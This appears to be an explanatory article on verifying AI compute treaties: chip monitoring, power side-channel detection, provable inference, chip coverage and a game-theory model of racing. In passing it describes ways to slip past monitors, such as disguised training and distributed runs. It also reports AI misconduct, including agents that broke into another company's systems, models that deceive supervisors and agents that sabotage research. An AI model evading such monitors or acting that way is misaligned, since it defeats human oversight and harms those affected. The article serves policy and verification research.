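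A machine can check a model against an approved list without any judgement. Whether an output reveals fraud or a covert influence campaign is much harder to judge, and Cankaya suggests using AI "inspector agents" for this. In one demonstration, Hausenloy and Li had Anthropic's Claude read records of power use, memory and temperature and judge whether the chips had been training or running a model. It is not yet known whether such agents can withstand deliberate attempts to mislead them. It is also a little uncomfortable that a treaty meant to keep AI under human control would depend on one AI system's judgement of others.

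### Accounting for memory and spare capacity

A matching re-run confirms that the chips did a declared job, but they could also have done other work, so the design includes two supporting checks.

Resource accounting compares the declared work with what the chips could have done. Suppose a pod of 300 chips provides 7,200 chip-hours a day, and re-running a sample suggests that the declared requests took 6,600, leaving 600, about 8 per cent, unexplained. The chips may have been waiting for customers during those hours. But if the same gap existed across 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40 per cent of that, the unexplained time would be enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in just under a year. The accounting therefore has to be quite precise, or the operator has to show that the chips were idle during the unexplained time.

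A memory wipe removes anything the chips should not be holding. The operator fills the pod's memory with incompressible random data, and the verifier asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the memory is full of this data, there is no room for an undeclared model. The verifier also times the replies to detect data fetched from another machine, which takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds, while a server can read its own memory in roughly 70 to 200. Afterwards, the operator reloads the approved model and resumes work.

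Cankaya expects wiping a pod's working memory to take tens of minutes and wiping its solid-state drives to take hours. A half-hour wipe would use about 2 per cent of the pod's capacity if done daily, and 0.3 per cent if done weekly. Amodo has published some first experiments with memory wipes, but as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's in a data centre.

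### Retrofits that depend on guards

An interlock on every chip would take years to reach most of the world's AI hardware. Cankaya wants a system that operators could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts that manufacturers already sell. It should cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

Apart from speed, another reason to avoid new chips is that they are hard to verify. Cankaya advises researchers to stop prioritizing processors that rival states could both trust, because nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden flaw. Arms-control researchers have worked on such electronics for three decades and, by Cankaya's account, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The MIRI design uses components that each side can inspect, or has each side check the other's results.

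A tap records only the traffic that passes through it, so if someone adds a cable that bypasses it, the records will be incomplete, however good the cryptography is. Cankaya therefore makes physical security a precondition. Guards, cameras and sensors would monitor who enters the data centre, what equipment they touch, how the taps are connected, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio or sound signals. Tamper-evident seals would help, but Cankaya does not expect them to be enough against a state in the near future.

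This moves much of the problem from the chip to the building, which seems reasonable for a few dozen very large sites but would be much less practical for thousands of small ones. A state would also have to accept foreign equipment, and possibly foreign guards, in some of its most sensitive facilities. The auditing environment needs the strictest protection because the verifier's own computers would handle weights and customer data there, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. That environment might fit in three server racks, which would be small enough to guard closely.

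Other parts of the design need research or testing. Taps on a pod's outside link are suited to monitoring inference, but monitoring training would require either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on its much faster internal links. Nobody knows exactly how much of a data centre's outgoing traffic a re-run could explain, since much of it is unrelated to inference. Nobody has seriously tried to break the taps' system of mutual checks.

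### Reading the power supply

A verifier might learn something useful without accessing the network, because a chip's electricity use changes with the work it does. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 models doing inference and three kinds of training, ten times each, along with 25 other workloads, such as an idle chip.

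*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that a classifier trained on recordings of this current distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for families of models it had not encountered. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent across nine types of GPU, using measurements from the chips' own sensors. Both results apply to operators who are not trying to hide anything. When researchers disguised training in ways that the classifiers had not learned to recognise, detection sometimes fell sharply. In the worst case that Rahman and Tajdari tested, it fell to 43 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp's worst results were between 48 and 88 per cent, although a second test brought detection back to at least 98 per cent.

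Kimpson taught a program to recognize declared work rather than training, and had it flag everything else. This approach suits a treaty, which can require operators to declare all their work and treat anything undeclared as a reason to investigate.

The experiment used 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200, which ran a small model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers. The program learned only from windows in which the chip was reading prompts, generating text or idling. It then flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, even though Kimpson had disguised some of it in five ways.

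For a more realistic test, Kimpson ran the program as a continuous monitor over a day of recordings. An alarm started only when the program flagged three out of five consecutive windows, so a single odd window would not set it off. The recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training, each lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, hidden among declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

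One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour,

or about 270,000 a day. If inspectors could deal with only ten a day, each chip would have to go 10,000 days, or more than 27 years, between false alarms.

The true rate could be much higher or lower. The chip was idle for almost all of the 8.8 hours, and the one false alarm came while it was idle. Kimpson's test day included only 0.475 hours of declared inference, with no false alarms, which is consistent with any rate up to about 6.3 an hour. To show with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 10,000 chip-days, researchers would need about 30,000 chip-days without one. A thousand chips could provide that in a month, so the experiment is quite practical.

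Automatic re-runs could spare people from investigating every alarm. Re-running 30 seconds of a chip's work for each of 270,000 alarms would occupy about 94 chips for a day, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the fleet. Current probes and network taps might therefore work well together, with the probes used to select which records to check. But a re-run would not clear an alarm from an idle chip, because there would be no declared work to repeat.

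The monitor also depends on good recordings of the declared work. In one of Kimpson's tests, the recordings left out idle time altogether, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. An inspector would notice that immediately. In another test, the program learned only from text generation, but Kimpson set its alarm threshold using idle time as well. This monitor raised no false alarms but missed all 188 episodes, and an inspector could not have seen from its behaviour that it wasn't working.

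Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly run known training to check that the monitor reacts. Spreading them out matters because a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days. An alarm would show only that the chip had done something undeclared, which might be an honest mistake.

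Classifiers can also mistake legitimate work for training. One published version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, trained to recognise disguised training, labelled all of Kimpson's prompt-reading windows as training. The ordinary version mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of them but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. It is not yet clear how either approach would perform on a frontier model that runs across thousands of chips and serves customers with very different needs, or against an operator who adapts to the detector.

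### Proving which model answered

Cryptography could remove the need to re-run requests in a guarded room. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve. After committing to a model's exact weights, a provider can use FlashProve to produce a zero-knowledge proof that a particular answer came from those weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a speed of about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The commitment took about 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

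Earlier systems were much slower. By Cankaya's figures, zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove a 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 2.5 tokens a second. FlashProve is more than 40 times as fast, though partly because it ran on a newer chip. Not long before FlashProve, some researchers were looking for alternatives to zero-knowledge proofs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) presents one that was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge proof on a single pass through Llama 2 7B.

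Proving an answer with FlashProve still takes far more computing than producing it. Pogorelec gives the overhead as about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference across the test runs, and 94 times at the heaviest load. If a provider proved one response in 1,000, the extra cost would be

72 ÷ 1,000 = 7.2 per cent, or 94 ÷ 1,000 = 9.4 per cent at the heaviest load.

This is just within Cankaya's upper limit of 10 per cent. Proving one in 10,000 would bring it below 1 per cent.

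A large provider probably wouldn't need to prove a fixed share of its responses. For Cankaya's fleet, proving one in 1,000 would mean 17 million proofs a day, but 3,000 are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that violations occur in no more than 0.1 per cent of responses. If each request had 1,024 tokens, one H100 could produce those 3,000 proofs in under eight hours. To rule out violations as rare as one in a million, the provider would need about 3 million proofs. These would take 323 H100s a full day, which is only 0.16 per cent of a fleet of 200,000.

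The most serious technical limit may be request length. Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the prototype accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, or several hundred words. An agent that works for hours can easily process hundreds of times as much, and agents are the systems most relevant to loss of control.

The proofs also depend on correct software. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove the protocol's security and to write a slow reference version of the program that checks the proofs. This reference version agreed with the fast version on every test. The team does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the released code match exactly, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

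*Sable* (2026) describes a rival system and reports that FlashProve's proofs are 6 to 27 times smaller than its own. Sable is not yet zero-knowledge, and its designers leave that to future work. If the checker is allowed to have the model's weights, other methods need less computation. In *TOPLOC*, the provider saves a compact hash of the model's intermediate calculations, which the checker compares with a re-run. In its tests, this method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. It could work for openly available models, or for secret ones inside an auditing environment.

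Razzaq lists several uses that Anthropic sees for FlashProve. Laboratories could detect tampering with their own servers, and regulators could make sure that providers serve only approved models. Regulators might also use it to confirm that hardware is doing inference, to help enforce rules that slow AI development. This last use would also require resource accounting, because a provider could prove every answer it gave to customers while using other chips for something else.

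### Pilots

Amodo is building a pilot of the re-running approach on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a statistical method for checking whether a declared model produced a given output, even when the re-run doesn't match it exactly. The firm is also working on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes. It hosted the H200 that Kimpson used.

Lucid Computing, a start-up in the same field, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team that tries to defeat the mechanisms has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its findings, including negative ones. This independence is valuable because developers in this field usually test their own tools. Most published numbers still come from a single chip or rack.

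Demand for such tools has grown quickly. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the United States government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. But in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), an overview of the field, the blogger David (in Somerville) judges that none of the technical tools are ready to deploy.

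### The dispute over inference-only rules

Some of this work is meant to support a simple rule that monitored data centres may run models but not train them. Supporters can point out that this is easier to check than most alternatives, because inspectors would not have to decide which training runs are acceptable and could monitor small pods instead of entire clusters.

The rule could also apply during a pause in AI development. David (in Somerville) expects that if states agreed to stop training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and use inspectors and satellites to confirm that they were off. Reliable checks would let states turn the data centres back on, so companies could keep serving customers. A pause would then cost companies less, and governments might find it easier to agree to one.

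One objection is that the rule forbids useful training. If a company discovered during a pause that its deployed model sometimes deceives its supervisors, the obvious remedy would be to retrain the model, which the rule would prohibit. The rule would also prohibit training small models for medicine or weather forecasting, and much research on making AI safer. States could permit declared runs at separate sites and check them with training transcripts, but then inspectors would again have to decide which runs to allow.

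Another objection is that inference and training overlap. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model has to generate so many attempts, so evidence that a chip was doing inference does not show that it played no part in training. Cankaya objects that inspectors who knew only how much compute went to training and how much to inference would learn little about whether a state was following other rules, such as running only approved models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a 2026 analysis, judged existing prototypes too weak to slow training, though its author later came to think stronger measures were feasible at short notice.

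An approved model can also contribute to AI development through inference alone, by acting as an agent that writes code, invents algorithms and analyses old experiments. If a pause on training allowed this work to continue, developers could have better training methods when the pause ended, and their first runs afterwards might produce more capable models than the ones the pause had prevented. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities research, a rule that could cover such agents as well as training runs.

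## How many chips must be covered, and must they enforce the rules?

The checks described so far work only on chips that inspectors can reach or that carry the right device. A treaty would have to settle how many chips need the device, and whether it should only report on its chip or also stop it. Aarne and Petrie treat these as separate choices. A targeted deployment puts guarantee processors only in selected data centres, such as those that train the most powerful models. A comprehensive deployment puts them on practically all new AI chips for data centres. Either deployment could be used for verification alone or for enforcement as well.

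### Selected data centres

The most modest arrangement is verification in selected data centres. Developers could prove claims about their training runs and evaluations there, and show that no other large job ran at the same site. Aarne and Petrie think this could start informally and later grow into a treaty. Even military data centres could take part while staying off outside networks and releasing only short statements of compliance.

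However, the proof covers only those sites, so a state could keep its declared data centres within the rules and train a forbidden model elsewhere. Rivals who suspected this might do the same, and the race would continue in secret.

Letting the devices block forbidden work at the same sites adds little, because a developer willing to break the rule, whether openly or secretly, will move the job to ordinary chips.

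Enforcement adds a guarantee about the future, because verification can only show what has happened so far. Suppose two laboratories would each pause large training runs if the other did. Each could set its chips to block any run above 10²⁶ FLOP for the next 90 days. Neither would have to worry about the other restarting next week on those chips, and neither would have accepted an outsider's rules indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie call these time-limited binding commitments. Their value depends on how much of the owner's compute they cover, since a laboratory that locks 100,000 chips but can rent another 100,000 has only halved its training speed.

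Enforcement at selected sites could also keep a model's weights on approved devices. Aarne and Petrie think this could support a strong international framework if other evidence showed that nobody was doing large training runs elsewhere. The main difficulty would be getting that evidence.

### Nearly all chips

Under comprehensive verification, nearly every owner of AI data-centre chips would prove some minimal claim, such as that their chips run only small jobs. So few chips would then lack verification devices that nobody could easily gather enough of them for a dangerous run.

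A device that only verifies cannot make its owner answer, though, and the owner may say that the chip is gone. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". A government might report that smugglers took some chips when they are really in a secret data centre. Suppose a country has 2 million H100-class chips and reports 1 per cent of them lost. At 40 per cent utilisation, those 20,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in

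10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

The excuse is believable only if chips do sometimes go missing, so reducing ordinary theft and smuggling would also make this kind of cheating harder.

Comprehensive enforcement deals with missing chips more directly, because the device stays with the chip and keeps blocking forbidden runs wherever it goes. Operating licences are another remedy. If the authority stops renewing them for missing chips, a government that has honestly lost some can show that nobody, including itself, can use those chips.

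The main danger is that enforcement might fail for only one side. If a state found a software flaw that unlocked millions of devices, its own chips would be unrestricted while its rivals' chips stayed restricted. It might even be able to block the repair, depending on who has to approve updates. Aarne and Petrie concede that this possibility could make the arrangement unacceptable to major powers. But enforcement also slows open withdrawal from the agreement. A state with its own chip factories would have to build up a stock of unrestricted chips, which would give others time to react.

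### The race argument

Critics object that states would cheat on any such agreement, or never join, because winning an AI race is worth too much. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple game between two states or blocs. Each can keep to the agreement or defect. Once one side discovers that the other has defected, it defects too, and an unrestricted race follows. The payoffs depend on three numbers:

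- W is the value of winning the race, when continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side.
- D is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as loss of control or a great-power war. This is worth 0.
- p is the chance that the first to defect wins, if there is no catastrophe. Losing is also worth 0.

The first defector can therefore expect W × (1 − D) × p, and cooperation is stable if

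W × (1 − D) × p < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. Cooperation then holds as long as p, a defecting state's chance of winning, is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 per cent. A state would need odds of almost three to one before defecting looked worthwhile, and quick detection should keep the odds much closer to even. The 10 per cent figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie reason that an uncoordinated race would be riskier than that.

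The result is sensitive to the value of winning, as the same formula shows:

| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (D) | Cooperation is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

In the last row, a state would defect even if moving first gave it no advantage. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that W would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount, so the optimistic conclusion depends heavily on setting W at 1.5.

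If the risk is high enough, racing does not pay even for a certain winner. Setting p to 1 gives the condition D > 1 − 1/W, which is 33 per cent when W is 1.5. (The report prints this threshold as 1/W, or 67 per cent, which does not follow from its own inequality.)

The decision to join works the same way, except that one side may start ahead. With W at 1.5, a leading side with an 80 per cent chance of winning would still do better by joining if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17 per cent. The other side could also offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

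Aarne and Petrie admit several simplifications. The most important may be that losing to a rival counts as no better than being wiped out. If losing were worth half as much as cooperation, the threshold in the main example would fall from 74 to 61 per cent. The model also leaves out partial violations, such as refusing a single inspection, and the possibility that a state with a big lead could give up some of it to be more cautious. Aarne and Petrie expect the general conclusion to hold in a more realistic model. But D is each government's own estimate, and a government that thinks catastrophe practically impossible and values winning at 2 would defect at anything better than even odds of winning.

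The model can also help in choosing between verification and enforcement. Under verification alone, a state that catches its rival cheating can abandon the rules the same day, which keeps p close to 50 per cent. Under enforcement, that state's own chips stay locked while its rival pulls ahead. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification to be more stable in most cases, unless breaking the rules for a few hours could be decisive, which they considered implausible in April 2025.

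Verification can also fail badly, because if the agreement collapses, every participant still has a large stock of unrestricted chips that it can turn to forbidden work at once. Tom Davidson makes a similar criticism of the plan in *AI 2040*, discussed below, and calls the idle compute "dry tinder". Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, suggests a version that restricts the amount of compute itself, which would leave less to redirect.

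### How likely detection has to be

Inspectors do not need to catch every violation to prevent most of them. A state that weighs costs and benefits will comply if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

Suppose a secret training run would bring a state an advantage worth $50 billion, and discovery would cost it $200 billion in sanctions and lost chip imports. To deter the run, the chance of detection must exceed 50 ÷ 200, or 25 per cent. In Shavit's example of a developer with 100,000 chips, each random inspection had about a 3.8 per cent chance of exposing the run. Eight inspections a year would be enough to deter a state with these incentives, because they would give a 27 per cent chance of catching it. A 90 per cent chance would take 60 inspections a year.

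It would not be enough against a state that expects the run to bring lasting dominance. If the gain were worth $1 trillion, a $200 billion penalty would not outweigh it, even if detection were certain. The penalty also has to be believable, and countries that depend on trade with the violator may be reluctant to impose it. Nor does a penalty undo a finished run. Deterrence therefore looks more promising for companies and cautious states than for a government that thinks it is about to gain lasting dominance.

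### How much compute could stay hidden

Even a comprehensive deployment would begin with new chips. Epoch AI puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and none of the chips that provide it has a guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie propose using manufacturers' records to take a census of existing chips, then recalling and retrofitting some of them. A fairly small number of large companies own most of the chips, which should make the census easier.

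Older chips would also make up a shrinking share of total capacity. Epoch AI finds that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued and every new chip carried a device, the chips without one would make up 30 per cent of world capacity after one year, 9 per cent after two and 3 per cent after three, though they could still do as much work as before.

Plan A, in the scenario *AI 2040*, is the best-known plan that puts a number on coverage. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people in every way, from 2030 to 2040. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two governments would trace existing chips through the sales records of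 companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, then move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side could send auditors. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, much less time than most estimates for secure custom chips. Gathering the chips at inspected sites would also let guards provide some of the protection otherwise expected from tamper-proof hardware.

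The scenario estimates that this process would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent of 20 million chips is 300,000. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days, or one as large as Grok 4's in 48 days. A hidden project of this size would be tiny compared with the rest of the world's AI industry, but it could easily exceed a fixed cap.

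The 98.5 per cent figure may also be optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute and 3.3 per cent of the world's. Inspectors could not trace these chips through Nvidia's sales records. The Chinese government may know where many of them are and could declare them under a treaty, but other states would struggle to tell whether its list was complete.

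How much a hidden project could achieve is uncertain. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents when the world has some 200 million. Larsen says the team's best guess is that a developer with a tenth of the research compute would take about six times as long to get through the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. This estimate assumes that the covert project cannot steal weights or methods from legal projects. Larsen adds that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

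Consumer hardware is another gap. The best gaming cards are not much less powerful than data-centre chips, but Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them. A state or large company that bought enough of them to matter would be easy to notice, and governments could ask distributors to document a random sample of sales. Small groups could still use gaming cards to run or fine-tune a model. Aarne and Petrie accept this because they assume such groups would not have the weights of the most powerful models. That assumption would fail if a developer published the weights or someone stole them.

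### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors could look for secret data centres or for missing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on the chips, because they pass through a narrow supply chain while data centres can be hard to find. Inspectors could begin without new technology by visiting known sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

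Aarne and Petrie would register chips both with and without guarantee processors, along with data centres, fabrication plants and some of the machines that make chips. Inspectors would visit a random selection of each, looking for undeclared clusters at data centres and checking that no production line at fabrication plants was making unregistered AI chips. Devices could also log every loss of power, and the owner would have to explain the gaps, since someone might have switched a chip off to tamper with it.

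Factories that make the devices need oversight of their own. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking about one finished device in 1,000 for extensive testing. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that at least one would end up in the sample is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

For 100 compromised devices, the same formula gives only 10 per cent. The paper therefore proposes giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that a saboteur could not arrange to buy the compromised ones.

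Power and heat sensing could help find large sites missing from the register. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading systems had more than 100,000 chips and used as much power as a medium-sized city. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre, but that nobody has published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. A cluster of 300,000 H100s would need at least 375 megawatts in one place, but the same load would be much harder to detect if it were spread over many industrial sites.

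Epoch AI estimates that its database, which draws on public sources, covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the capacity of the world's GPU clusters in early 2025. Coverage was 43 per cent for Meta but less than 4 per cent for Google's own chips, and it was particularly poor for Chinese companies. Governments can demand records that Epoch cannot, but only from companies under their jurisdiction.

Intelligence agencies would supply some of the missing information. Aarne and Petrie expect them to watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits, companies that look like fronts, and new buildings with no clear purpose. Spies have helped find undeclared nuclear sites, including the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. But such evidence is hard to share, and an accused state can dismiss it as invented.

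### Training spread over many sites

Most of these methods assume that a large training run needs a large cluster, but newer training techniques let groups of chips work separately for longer and send each other less data. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulates this kind of training over ordinary internet connections. The results suggest that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold while keeping each site too small to need registering.

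Training this way would be expensive. Rahman finds that efficiency falls as the number of sites grows, and that reaching 10²⁶ FLOP under the strictest proposed registration rule would take several billion dollars' worth of hardware. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 200 times less than the simulated run. But Ansari thinks that if distributed training keeps improving, frontier runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

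Rahman rates the possible countermeasures as follows and recommends the first four.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
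| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limiting internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is less than 300 kilometres from the server. If thousands of chips stopped replying, that would also be a warning. The limit on memory restricts how large a model a small site can hold, which forces the developer to use more sites, make more purchases and hire more staff, any of whom might reveal what the developer is doing.

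No single measure on the list would defeat a state, but Rahman concludes that a combination would make distributed training detectable again. Guarantee processors could help where they are installed, since Aarne and Petrie expect them to recognise and block forbidden runs that span several sites. Until they are in place, inspectors may have to cover far more sites, because Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with about 5,000 chips could matter if several worked together.

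### Why a fixed compute limit erodes

Better algorithms weaken a compute limit even if nobody evades it, and cheaper chips add to the effect. Rahman uses an estimate that each year pre-training algorithms become three times as efficient, the low end of the range Barnett collected, while chips deliver about 1.37 times as much computing per dollar. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $6 million in two years and $350,000 in four.

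The same arithmetic applies to hidden chips. Each year, a secret stock of 300,000 chips becomes a smaller share of the world's total, but it can train models that would have needed 900,000 chips the year before. To keep capabilities at the same level, a treaty would have to cut its cap by two-thirds every year, and the rules would soon apply to universities and small companies.

One response is to slow algorithmic progress as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research along with large training runs. After corresponding with its authors, Rahman assumes that efficiency would still improve by 50 per cent a year under such a treaty. The compute needed for a given capability would then take 5.7 years to fall tenfold, instead of 2.1.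 The delay is substantial, but research is harder to monitor than training because developing a good idea may take only a few people and some small experiments.

Aarne and Petrie think the erosion matters less than it seems. Better algorithms help large developers too, so those with the most compute should stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend everyone against weaker ones. Governments would need to control only the frontier as it moves. This is a reasonable argument for rules that let the frontier advance safely. It works less well for a treaty that holds every law-abiding developer to the same fixed cap, because a developer that exceeded the cap might have the strongest model.

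### What arms control suggests

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, gives a more hopeful assessment. It examines which agreements states could verify under four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve quickly, militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work.

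| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
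| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The fifth row matters most for compute monitoring. Harack and colleagues think states could achieve this with simple verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that all sides have checked, where they could run private computations. Aarne and Scher are among the co-authors, so this is not a fully independent endorsement. The study assumes that distributed training works well, so the scheme would have to include small data centres as well as large ones.

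Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that better verification can make new agreements possible. Towards the end of the Cold War, better ways of checking missiles widened the range of deals that both sides could accept.

How much monitoring is enough can be a political question, as it was when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also be spies. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that most needed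 inspections. Nearly half a century later, the United States and Russia allowed each other 18 inspections a year at nuclear sites, which Rahman cites as a precedent for AI.

Daley warns against taking the nuclear comparison too far. Some arms treaties depended on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable and roughly equal. A state that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has no such reason for restraint. Similarly, a high value of W makes cooperation unstable in Aarne and Petrie's model. Daley therefore considers a weaker agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting their size. This would reduce the risk of surprise and might be easier to sign, but it would not stop either side from training a dangerous model.

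Even this could run into the problem that helped defeat the wider test ban, because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's secrets. Daley argues that AI makes the problem worse, because better analysis tools let inspectors detect more violations from the same records but also infer more about how a rival trains its models. The rival then has reason to release less, and the remaining doubts give the treaty's domestic opponents grounds to demand more intrusive checks.

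## Which routes to loss of control would this close?

No rule checked at the chip completely closes any of the main routes to loss of control. Monitoring is most useful for slowing AI research, which uses a great deal of compute, and least useful against agents that misbehave during work their developer has approved.

| Route | Most useful measure | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer skips safety work because its rivals do | Checked minimums for safety research and supervision | Careless work, and warnings that nobody acts on |
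| AI speeds up AI research faster than people can oversee it | A checked limit on the share of compute spent on research | Mislabelled work, and ideas that need few experiments |
| A model's weights leave the developer's control | Encryption that lets only approved chips run the model | A single broken device |
| Agents use the developer's computers for unapproved work | Records of which jobs have a working monitor | Misbehaviour within an approved job |
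| An AI is already running on outside hardware | Licences that expire | Older chips, and licensed chips whose owners suspect nothing |

### Safety work under competition

A careful developer may lose customers or research time to a rival that cuts corners. Monitoring can help where the safety work uses compute. Aarne and Petrie's supervision quota would cover deployed models. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, would add a minimum for safety research, which might be 25 per cent of each company's compute.

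Monitoring a chip doesn't reveal whether the research running on it is about safety, because training a small model to study deception looks much like training one to test a better algorithm. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies publish the code and results of nearly everything they run on the safety share. A company that used this share for capabilities research would pay for the compute, and its competitors would benefit from the published results. The minimum safety share would start at around 5 per cent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it to improve capabilities.

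Researchers may avoid experimenting on their company's best models if publishing the results would reveal how the models work. Those are the models that most need study. Auditors could let researchers withhold some details, case by case.

These checks would let rivals know how much compute each of them uses for safety. But many important safety decisions, such as delaying a release or stopping a job when an alarm goes off, need hardly any compute. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Requiring a minimum amount of safety compute would not have made anyone act on those warnings.

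### AI research that outruns oversight

If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, capabilities could improve faster than people can test them or notice sabotage. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project proposed that companies first publish "verified compute allocation disclosures", which are regular, independently audited reports on how they used their chips. The companies would then move compute away from capabilities research.

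The disclosures would work as follows:

1. The company logs every job, with the chips it used, the time it took and who started it. For research jobs, the log includes the code and data, and identifies any agent that started the job. For inference, it includes the model, the amount of text, and whether the output later goes into training.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips to a common unit. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
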